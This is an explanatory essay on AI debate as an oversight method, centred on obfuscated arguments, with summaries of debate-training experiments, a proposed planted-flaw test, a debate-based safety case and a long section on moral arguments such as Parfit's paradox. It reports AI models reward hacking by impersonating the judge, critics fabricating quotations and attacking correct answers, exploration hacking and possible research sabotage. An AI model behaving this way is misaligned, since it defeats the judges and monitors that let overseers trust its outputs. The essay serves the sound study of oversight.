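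When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol, they left open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent, and how often debaters can find independent evidence in practice. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post gave a reason for doubt, writing that wrong beliefs come in sets and that people use some of these beliefs to explain away contradictions caused by the rest. Nine arguments from someone with one worldview may share a single mistake, as could nine moral judgements by people who grew up in one culture.

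### Barnes and the designers of the protocol

Barnes thought the 2025 protocol left the original problem unsolved, because she had never doubted that liars could be kept from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also found the title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, somewhat misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version keeps the title, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in the abstract that they "mitigate" the problem.

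Barnes gave two broad reasons for hope. Researchers may find a protocol that can tell when the debaters would know where to look for a mistake, or obfuscated arguments may rarely cause trouble in practice. Her method for constructing them might not work for every false claim, since it needs many relevant subclaims that neither debater can settle. She thought that fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together might be enough to make it fail. Debaters might also usually be able to find a compact, stable argument for whatever they know. She wrote that the honest debaters in her physics experiments may simply have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

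She also thought exceptions were easy to find, and cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. An AI can learn to translate between two languages by reading a lot of text in each, without ever seeing a translated sentence. It may then know what a foreign word means, and thousands of sentences may support its answer. But a few of those sentences wouldn't be convincing on their own, because a judge who doesn't speak the language can't tell what any one of them shows without first knowing what the other words in it mean.

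The designers agreed with much of this. Irving replied that an argument has to be compact as well as stable, and that one can be traded against the other. The aim is for a debate to produce evidence about who is lying quickly. In the sensitivity-based protocol, a false answer may be caught in only one of every ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates, where ρ is the argument's sensitivity and *d* is the number of splits. That is one in 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 debates for an argument with a sensitivity of 3 and six splits, but one in 10<sup>2</sup> = 100 for an argument with a sensitivity of 10 and two splits. A liar is therefore caught sooner with the second argument, which is more fragile but shorter.

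Pfau wanted to study how often stable arguments exist, but thought the answer mattered less. He argued that people who use current language models already have good reason to expect training on questions with checkable answers to carry over usefully to less clear-cut ones. Debate would then have to make this carry-over more reliable without using too many resources, rather than establish every conclusion from scratch. On that view, a protocol that covers only some true conclusions could still be worth using if what the AI learns from those debates extends to the others.

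Pfau proposed a way to find out how often debaters can construct stable arguments. The debaters read a proof in a textbook, and the judge, who can't see it, has to decide whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic doesn't settle the question, and the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau chose this task as a stand-in for advice about research, such as which experiment to run next. He admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case.

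Another commenter offered an everyday question with an unstable answer: is the largest human male? Suppose the argument rests on an estimate of how often a random man is larger than a random woman. Near 50%, a slight change in that estimate can have a large effect on the answer. Take two groups of four billion people whose heights follow bell curves with the same spread:

| Chance that a random man is taller than a random woman | Chance that the tallest person is a man |
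|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | about 56% |
| 55% | about 76% |
| 60% | about 91% |

The very tallest people come from the far end of each curve, where a small difference between the averages matters much more. A difference in spread matters too. If the averages were equal but men's heights varied 5% more, the tallest person would be a man about 87% of the time. So an argument can draw on data about billions of people and still be fragile if the data bear on the wrong quantity. In reality, men are taller by a wide enough margin that the answer is safe, and Alice could also cite measurements of the tallest known people.

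### What to do about truths without sturdy arguments

One option is to give the challenger more computing time and see whether the verdict changes, a test from the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. Suppose Alice claims that a 380-kilometre delivery route is within 1% of the shortest possible. If Bob finds no better route with ten times her computing time, her claim becomes more believable.

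Extra time helps much less when the flaw is hidden. Suppose one leaf in 1,024 is false and Bob can check 20. Ten times as much computing lets him check 200 and raises his chance of finding the flaw from 2% to 20%. If he still finds nothing, a judge who was 50% confident in the argument should move only to about 55%. With RSA-2048, even a thousand times the computing used in the largest factoring effort so far would not change the wrong verdict.

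A changed verdict is also hard to interpret. Both protocols protect an honest Alice from an opponent with unlimited computing power, but only if she has a sturdy argument. If she doesn't, a dishonest Bob might use his extra time to find a more persuasive objection to a true claim. Developers would have to give Alice more time as well and see whether she could answer the objection.

The other option is to trust some of what an AI has learned from data without asking for an argument in each case. Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from examples. Debate checks reasoning, while imitative generalisation (also called "learning the prior"), which Barnes discussed on AXRP, is meant for knowledge that comes from examples.

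For examples *x*<sub>*i*</sub> with correct answers *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, the method looks for the written guide, *z*, with the highest value of

log *P*(*z*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*)

Here *P*(*z*) is how probable people consider the guide before seeing the examples, and the other term measures how much probability they give to the correct answers when they follow it. People, or an AI that imitates them, then use the winning guide on new cases. The AI contributes a text that people can read, and people do the generalising, which an ordinary AI may do in ways nobody can inspect.

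In Barnes's husky example, suppose there are 100 labelled photographs. People using a guide that says to look for snow give each correct label a probability of 99%. People using a guide that describes the dog's coat, ears and face give each one 98%. The full set of correct labels is then about 2.8 times as probable under the snow guide. If people consider the dog guide 1,000 times as plausible beforehand, they will still strongly favour it. But the snow guide's advantage grows with every similar photograph, and after about 680 photographs it would overtake the dog guide. Human judgement about plausibility can correct for a misleading set of examples only up to a point.

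A good guide could give the judge the background that the honest debater can't put into an argument. In Barnes's debate about the two water pipes, the judge might learn from a physics guide, drawn from thousands of solved problems, that arguments from energy are usually right on such problems and piecemeal arguments about pressure often go wrong. The judge could then side with the honest debater even though nobody had found the flaw.

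A guide to everything an AI knows about physics could be too long for anyone to read. People would then need help, perhaps from another debate, to decide whether it was plausible. If one misleading passage among thousands could spoil the guide's advice, the problem of obfuscated arguments would arise again in that debate. Barnes and Christiano thought machine-learning experiments or theoretical work would be a better way to investigate such methods than further debates between people.

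## What do debates between language models show so far?

In the best-known debate experiments of 2023 and 2024, the debaters argued over questions about a short story that they could read and the judge could not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model on such debates and raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. But a debater could often answer the question by quoting the right passage, so these debates were unlikely to involve flaws that neither the opponent nor the judge could find.

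In 2026, researchers ran larger training experiments in which judges could see the whole problem. None of these experiments measured obfuscation directly. The researchers would have recorded an obfuscated argument as an ordinary mistake, in which the judge accepted a false answer. To recognise it as obfuscated, they would also have needed to know that the critic was sure the answer was wrong but couldn't find the error.

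### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. They began with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Stronger models stood in for the human judge and settled each leaf by majority vote.

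After every round of debates, Guan and Hou adjusted Bob to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the correct labels. Every fifth round, they adjusted Alice, which earned rewards for finding subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 0.6. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's last subclaim had no direct connection to the one it was supposed to support. Bob gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, although he had access to the passage.

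Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn, not just to scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. When Alice's subclaims don't bear on her claim, the rewards are weak evidence of whether she is honest.

The experiment could not have revealed an obfuscated argument either. Guan and Hou kept the argument trees shallow, built no arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Their Bob also gave each subclaim a separate probability instead of the conditional probabilities the theory calls for. The experiment failed to train the debaters, and it leaves open whether the protocol works against hidden flaws.

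### A critic who always objects

Google DeepMind had more success with a simpler game, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is correct. The judge gives eight separate verdicts. If six favour Alice, she receives 0.75 points and Bob 0.25. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learns both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, can solve about two thirds of the problems itself and doesn't change during training. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

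For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob. She soon learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses (reward hacking), and her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob in the game, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak was also slightly higher:

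| What Alice trained on | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, without Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

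Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. Without a length limit, his critiques grew long and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did. With an even weaker judge, he made up quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

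Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one that Wells and colleagues ran in 2026. Alice's answers improved in that experiment too, but Bob learned to attack correct answers with spurious criticisms, and the weak judge increasingly rejected those answers. Alice can keep improving under such a judge because training favours whichever of her answers get more reward. If Bob gets the judge to reject 90% of correct answers and 99% of wrong ones, a correct answer still gets ten times as much reward on average.

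Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because they care about him only as a way to get accurate rewards for Alice. They compare him to a defence lawyer who has to make the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty.

This could be a problem with obfuscated arguments, where an honest Bob can say that there is a mistake but not which step contains it. The judge learns nothing from that claim if training has taught Bob to make it about true answers too.

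In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob a fixed set of Alice's solutions and used the correct answers to train him in two ways. He became accurate when he only had to say whether a solution was correct, but improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. An obfuscated argument could produce this result, because the critic can tell that the answer is wrong but can't get the judge to see it. A stubborn or erratic judge would have the same effect, though, and the researchers think this is the likely reason. They could have distinguished the two explanations by recording how often Bob correctly identified the first wrong step.

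### When does a critique help the judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates without training any models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the solution. The study compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution and there is no critic.

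They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378. On this measure, debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge:

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks the answer in consultancy | Judge checks the answer in debate |
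|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the answer itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each matters. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Replies after the critic's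 first statement made no measurable difference.

In June, the same researchers added mathematics problems. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate did better than consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the five, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 after seeing only the solution. Debate looked better than consultancy in that pairing because the solver's speeches in its own defence had lowered the judge's score.

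Judges also relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it recognised correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that judges mostly approved whatever the critic said. That would be dangerous if the critic had learned to win, like the one in the DeepMind experiments.

A reader objected that this setup was a more elaborate way of grading answers rather than an adversarial debate. The difference matters for obfuscation because neither model had a reason to defend an answer it knew was false. Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. That explanation is doubtful, since Barnes ran into the problem in physics debates with several rounds. It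 matters more that the solver was trying to answer correctly and that its solutions were short enough for the critic to check.

The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict the effects of training. For each problem, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took more than 52,000 calls to the model and cost about $500 per problem. Instead of training the model to win, the researchers calculated what would happen if it drew *n* solutions at random and used the one that the judge liked best. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the chance of using the one ranked *r* is

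(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and 18% when *n* is 10. The same method can select the critiques that do the most damage.

In the Arcadia study of programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate, but adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to accuracy. The study covered only 28 problems and suggests that these may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic.

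The question matters for obfuscation because Alice may learn to make mistakes that look hidden to a fixed critic but that a trained one would find. The Arcadia critics also had to write their critiques without thinking privately first, and finding a mistake takes some work even in a short solution. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them.

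People may gain more from debates than weak AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known facts in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater wrote three statements of up to 100 words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. When groups of judges combined their answers by weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

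Human judges were still right only 57.6% of the time. The debaters argued about facts that the judges couldn't look up, so the judges had to decide which side sounded more plausible. Their mistakes are weak evidence about whether they could follow an argument down to a checkable step, or about what would happen if nobody knew which step was wrong.

### Why short solutions hide so little

Solutions to competition problems don't give a flaw many places to hide. A critic can check every step, and can often manage without reading the solution at all:

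- In mathematics, it can solve the problem itself and look for the first place where the two solutions differ.
- In programming, it can give an input for which the program produces the wrong output. This proves that the program is wrong even if nobody has found the faulty line.
- In the visual puzzles, it can apply the proposed rule to the examples and show where it fails.

Alice is also usually trying to solve the problem and believes her answer. Any mistake she makes is therefore more likely to be in a hard step than an easy one, so Bob can check the hardest steps first.

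Researchers choose such tasks because they need to know the correct answers to measure whether debate works. But the solutions don't have to be short, since researchers can also build a long problem around an answer they already know.

Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". An experiment can miss the problem by averaging over all debates. Suppose judges are right in 80% of ordinary debates but only 20% of those with an obfuscated argument, and such arguments turn up in one debate in 20. Overall accuracy then falls only from 80% to 77%. To have a good chance of detecting that drop, an experiment would need roughly 2,900 debates from this mix and another 2,900 with no obfuscated arguments. If the researchers knew which debates contained obfuscated arguments, a dozen or so of each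 kind would often be enough.

### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would compare arguments that contain a planted flaw with sound arguments of the same length on the same kind of subject. In a test using contracts, for example, Alice might claim that nothing in a contract of 1,024 clauses allows the supplier to raise the price. This would be true of half the contracts. In the other half, the experimenters would have changed a definition in one clause so that a distant clause permits a price rise. They would tell both debaters whether the contract contains such a change, but not where.

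Each contract would need a check before the experiment. Strong models should fail to find the change even with plenty of time, since a flaw they can find isn't hidden. Neither people nor a model trained for the purpose should be able to identify the altered contracts by their wording. Otherwise, judges might do well by noticing clumsy editing, which a real obfuscated argument doesn't have to contain.

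The experimenters could then compare three kinds of debate:

| Contract | What Bob knows | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Which clauses matter | Whether the judge understands the flaw once someone points it out |
| Altered | Only that a flaw exists | Whether an honest critic can win without finding the flaw |
| Sound | That no flaw exists, but he has to attack | Whether the judge rejects true claims |

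Suppose judges reject Alice's claim 95% of the time when Bob can point to the clauses, 55% of the time when he knows only that there is a flaw, and 50% of the time when the contract is sound. The judges understand the flaw when they see it, but without its location, they are only 5 percentage points more likely to reject a false claim than a true one. If they had rejected just 60% when Bob could point to the clauses, the main problem would be their understanding of contracts.

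The length of the contracts should vary, perhaps from 16 clauses to 1,024. If length makes the flaw hard to find, Bob should win nearly all debates about short contracts and fewer as they get longer. A protocol meant to prevent obfuscation should stop Alice from gaining from altered contracts of any length. The newer protocols reject fragile arguments, and a claim that depends on every clause of a contract is fragile, so testers would have to count separately how often the protocol also rejects Alice's true claims.

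Irving has called for more debates with human participants and for collections of problems designed to probe obfuscated arguments. Barnes favours well-informed, trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She would ask whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so researchers have to keep each one quick and shallow. A judge with little time may also miss a flaw that Bob has explained well.

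Planting flaws in arguments would show how well a protocol handles obfuscated arguments, but not whether AIs learn to produce them. To test that, researchers would have to train Alice to win, let her write her own arguments for false claims, and count how many of those arguments defeated Bob even though he had privately marked the claim as false. They could then give stronger critics more time to look for the flaws. If a slightly better critic finds a flaw at once, Bob's failure to find it reflects poor training more than obfuscation.

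Training debaters well enough for this is difficult. Guan and Hou put tests with deep trees and hidden flaws at the end of their research plan. They first want subclaims that bear on the claims above them, reliable verdicts on the leaves, and a Bob whose probabilities are accurate before he plays against Alice.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the AI answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, after which the developers reset it. Each task would take a person about 5 to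 15 days.

The developers would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
- Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Further training while the AI is in use keeps the error rate low.
- Errors at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

If obfuscated arguments win debates, an AI can play extremely well and still give many false answers. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, but the theorem behind it proves only that a suitable Bob exists. Developers would need evidence that the Bob they have trained can keep Alice from gaining an advantage through hidden flaws. They would have to collect it on research tasks that take days, because success on competition problems is weak evidence that Bob can handle arguments of that size.

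They would also need to know how many research questions have stable arguments, since the protocol returns no answer to the rest.

Exploration hacking is another difficulty for the claim about training. An AI might avoid trying strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training never reinforces them. One check in the sketch is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her rewards fall. If they don't, that suggests the debaters had not been holding back. But if the rules let obfuscated arguments win, Bob would also make no progress against an Alice who used them. The check would also need hidden-flaw tests to distinguish her from an honest Alice.

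The DeepMind experiments modestly support the claim about training. Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training play each other. After about 40% of training, neither was clearly improving or cycling through the same strategies. This shows that learning had levelled off, which can happen well short of the best possible play.

The sketch covers only settings where a few errors do little harm and developers can retrain the AI before the errors add up. Even in these settings, according to the sketch, nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind. The lower the tolerable error rate, the more testing a case would take. To show with 95% confidence that the judge accepts fewer than 1% of false claims defended by arguments with hidden flaws, developers would need to run about 300 debates over such claims without the judge accepting any. The result would hold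 only for arguments like those tested.

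## Does the problem arise for questions about values?

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers. People also want advice on questions without an answer key, such as whether a city should move a cemetery to build a clinic. Obfuscated arguments defend false conclusions, so the problem arises for these questions only if their answers can be false.

### What counts as a mistake?

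*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines the right answer as the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, had learned to avoid their own biases, and could think for as long as they liked. The paper calls this state reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy. Irving and colleagues used a similar standard in 2018, treating the whole tree of points and counterpoints as the reason for an answer and a short debate as evidence about that tree.

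By this standard, an argument is flawed if it contains a step that the judge would reject on full reflection. The flaw is hidden if nobody can easily identify that step. Suppose Alice defends moving the cemetery with 200 small comparisons, each weighing a loss against a gain. One of them may wrongly treat visiting a grave like any other outing. Both AIs have learned how people's opinions of such plans change over the years, so they can predict that the judge would eventually reject this plan, but neither knows which comparison the judge would reject.

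People's reflection may not lead to a single end point. The 2019 paper admits that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of reasoning and feeling. The same judge might settle permanently on supporting the plan if they heard about the clinic's patients first, or on opposing it if they heard about the bereaved families first. Alice's conclusion would then be neither right nor wrong by this standard.

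Others believe that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone concludes about them. On that view, a judge could reflect forever and still accept a false step, and no method that relies on human judgement would expose it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes no position on whether such truths exist, but points out that developers cannot yet use them as a target for training. At best, debate can lead judges to the conclusions they would reach on reflection.

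### A short argument with no agreed flaw

Philosophers have spent about forty years on a real argument that many of them think goes wrong somewhere. Derek Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compares several populations in a past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. With some invented numbers for how well people's lives go, his Mere Addition Paradox runs as follows:

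1. In A, everyone lives in Europe, Asia and Africa at a level of 100, and the Americas are empty.
2. A+ adds an equally large group in the Americas at a level of 60. Their lives are well worth living and harm nobody. Few people would say that it would be better if this group had never existed, so A+ is not worse than A.
3. In Divided B, both groups live at 85. One group has lost 15 and the other has gained 25, which raises the total and removes the inequality. Divided B is therefore better than A+.
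4. In B, people cross the ocean and the groups meet. Nothing else changes, so B is as good as Divided B.

It follows that B is not worse than A. Yet most people believe B is worse, because it has twice as many people and all of them are worse off than anyone in A.

Similar steps lead from B to ever larger populations with ever worse lives. They end at Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and contain little but "muzak and potatoes". Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that some population like Z would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

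His steps show only that each population is not worse than the one before, which doesn't put Z above A if some populations can't be ranked against each other. Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes this gap with a version that needs only two comparisons:

| World | People and their level of welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
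| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains a little and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z is better than A+, because the same people have higher total and average wellbeing, shared equally. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one comparison to the next, Z is better than A.

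Philosophers don't agree on which step fails, or on whether any does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sorts their responses into eight groups, one of which is to accept the conclusion. Those who reject it have to give up something else that seemed obvious:

| Reply | What it denies | An awkward consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Only average welfare matters | That adding people below the average does no harm | One person in constant torture is worse than millions in slightly milder torture |
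| A life adds value only above a set level | That adding lives barely worth living does no harm | Adding tormented people can be better than adding people with worthwhile lives |
| "Better than" is not transitive | That the two comparisons combine | Every choice among the populations may be wrong |
| No number of drab lives can make up for the loss of the best things in life | That enough small goods outweigh a great one | Two almost identical kinds of day can differ hugely in value |

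Gustaf Arrhenius has also proved that a set of plausible conditions on how to rank populations is inconsistent. We must reject at least one of the conditions, but the proof doesn't establish which one.

Neither Parfit nor Huemer compares the paradox with obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument has too many steps to check, whereas anyone can read all of Parfit's steps in a few minutes. Doubly-efficient debate would not help, because Alice can write out the whole argument and the judge will read each premise and accept it.

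A sensitivity limit wouldn't stop Alice either. Huemer's argument depends on three principles, so its sensitivity is 3, which is below the limit of 4 in the earlier examples. Whichever principle Bob picks, the judge will probably agree with it. But Alice could also have defended the opposite answer by asking the judge directly whether Z is worse than A. The theorems assume that a judge's answers to the subclaims fit the right answer to the claim, but if the judge's beliefs contradict each other, Alice can win with either answer.

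The last reply in the table is closer to a long obfuscated argument. Suppose a thousand kinds of day are ordered from best to worst, each differing from the next by something like a pinprick, and some number of the best days is worth more than any number of the worst. Arrhenius showed that there must then be two neighbouring kinds of day where some number of the better is worth more than any number of the worse. A critic can be sure that the sequence has a break somewhere and still find nothing wrong at any particular point.

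### Can the judge simply reject the conclusion?

The English philosopher G. E. Moore famously answered sceptics who argued that nobody can know anything about the outside world. He said he was more certain that he knew he had a pencil in front of him than that any of the sceptics' assumptions was true. Tristram McPherson's *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (2009) gives the general form of this argument: if a surprising thesis were true, some common-sense belief would be false, but that belief is true, so the thesis is false.

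McPherson points out that this reply, if it works, shows that the sceptic's argument has a mistake but not where it is. Applied to Parfit's paradox, the reply is that Z is plainly worse than A, so at least one premise must be false. An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position when he tells the judge that there is an error but can't say where. McPherson was not writing about AI debate, so this comparison isn't his.

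Parfit accepts part of the reply, agreeing that the beliefs contradict each other and that one must be rejected. But he doesn't think anyone can reject the claim that A+ is not worse than A just because it conflicts with the other beliefs, since each of those also conflicts with the rest. In his view, to reject the claim, one must find it bad in itself that the extra people ever lived.

The longer the argument, the less doubt Moore's reply requires about each step. If an argument is valid, the probability that its conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. A judge who is 95% sure that Z is worse than A must therefore have doubts about Huemer's three principles that add up to at least 95 percentage points. That averages about 32 points each, which is a lot for principles that seem obvious. In an argument with 1,024 steps, the average would need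 to be only about 0.09 points per step. Moore's reply is therefore easier to believe against a long argument, which is where an honest Bob needs it, but a dishonest Bob can also use it against a long argument for a true conclusion.

Huemer agrees that people sometimes know an argument is wrong without finding the flaw. They know that things move, for example, even if they can't answer Zeno's ancient arguments that motion is impossible. But intuitions can also be wrong, and he suggests five questions for deciding whether to revise one:

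- Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions?
- Could a bias or common mistake explain it?
- Do several independent arguments count against it?
- Does it lack support from other intuitions or from a satisfactory theory?
- Is there a natural explanation of why the opposite would be true?

Huemer thinks the intuition against Z does badly on all five. People may prefer A because they imagine living in each world and overlook how many people get to live at all in Z. They also can't picture very large numbers, so a billion lives and a trillion feel much the same.

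McPherson thinks Moore's reply is considerably weaker in ethics than against scepticism. Confidence alone can't justify the reply, because wishful thinking produces confidence too. Belief in the outside world has other support, since hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts it, giving it up would upset a huge number of other beliefs, and it is hard to explain away as a bias.

In *Ethical Mooreanism* (2021), Jonathan Fuqua argues that some moral claims are as secure as Moore's examples, and more secure than the combined premises of any sceptical argument against them. That is plausible for the claim that torturing children for fun is wrong, but much less plausible for claims comparing enormous imaginary populations.

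Unwelcome moral conclusions have also sometimes been right. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote a defence of legalising sex between men but never published it. England did not begin to decriminalise sex between men until 1967. Most of Bentham's contemporaries could have replied that his conclusion was absurd, so one of his premises must be false. McPherson's *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?* considers the same reply on behalf of people who eat meat, and warns against assuming that all replies of this kind are equally good. A dishonest Bob could use such a reply to protect a prejudice, and a judge who shares the prejudice would be inclined to believe him.

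A track record could help the judge decide when to trust Bob. In McPherson's 2009 paper, two diners calculate their shares of a bill and get different results. If both know that one of them is better at arithmetic, they can accept that person's answer without looking for the other's mistake. A judge could similarly trust an AI that had often been right about which arguments were flawed. Such a record is easy to build in arithmetic, but for moral questions it would require cases that people had already settled through long reflection.

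### Can moral support be sturdy?

Philosophers also use "reflective equilibrium" to mean the method of comparing general principles with judgements about particular cases and adjusting both until they fit together. Many separate judgements may then support the resulting view, much as many studies can support a scientific claim.

Parts of the population debate have this structure. Total welfare and equality both favour moving from A+ to Divided B, so someone who cares about only one of them can still accept the step. Huemer says four lines of argument support the repugnant conclusion itself. If several of them relied on the same assumption, such as transitivity, a mistake in that assumption could undermine all of those arguments.

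Adding judgements helps only if they are right more often than not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that majority votes can make bad judgement worse as well as good judgement better. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Moral intuitions are often not independent either, since many of them may share a single cause, such as the difficulty with large numbers. Debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post about using AIs to do safety research. The paper behind it, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), adds that AIs' outputs may be more correlated than people's, because the AIs share training data and even weights. Asking several copies of a model for a moral judgement could therefore give a false impression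 of agreement.

### When people err in the same way

A bias that affects every judge is a problem for debate on any subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to mistakes of this kind, which researchers call systematic errors. Debate could even strengthen a bias, because a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed will reward the debater who confirms it.

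Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people wrongly answer at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The rules let Bob overrule up to that fraction of their answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

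This test is demanding. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob may overrule 100 answers. If Alice's conclusion is decided by a majority of separate judgements, and all of them favour her, Bob can defeat her by overruling half of them. She therefore needs at least 201 judgements, and few moral arguments have that many.

Bob also mustn't wait to see where the debate is going before he chooses which answers to overrule. Irving would therefore save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it whether to overrule each answer. The judge's side could test the copy on randomly chosen questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers. Irving sees a difficulty with this plan, because the copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance.

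It also matters which questions the 1% refers to. If it refers to the questions people normally face, people could be wrong about every question concerning imaginary populations and still be right 99% of the time overall, because such questions almost never come up. If it refers to the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, the assumption is harder to believe, because debaters may steer towards strange questions that people answer badly.

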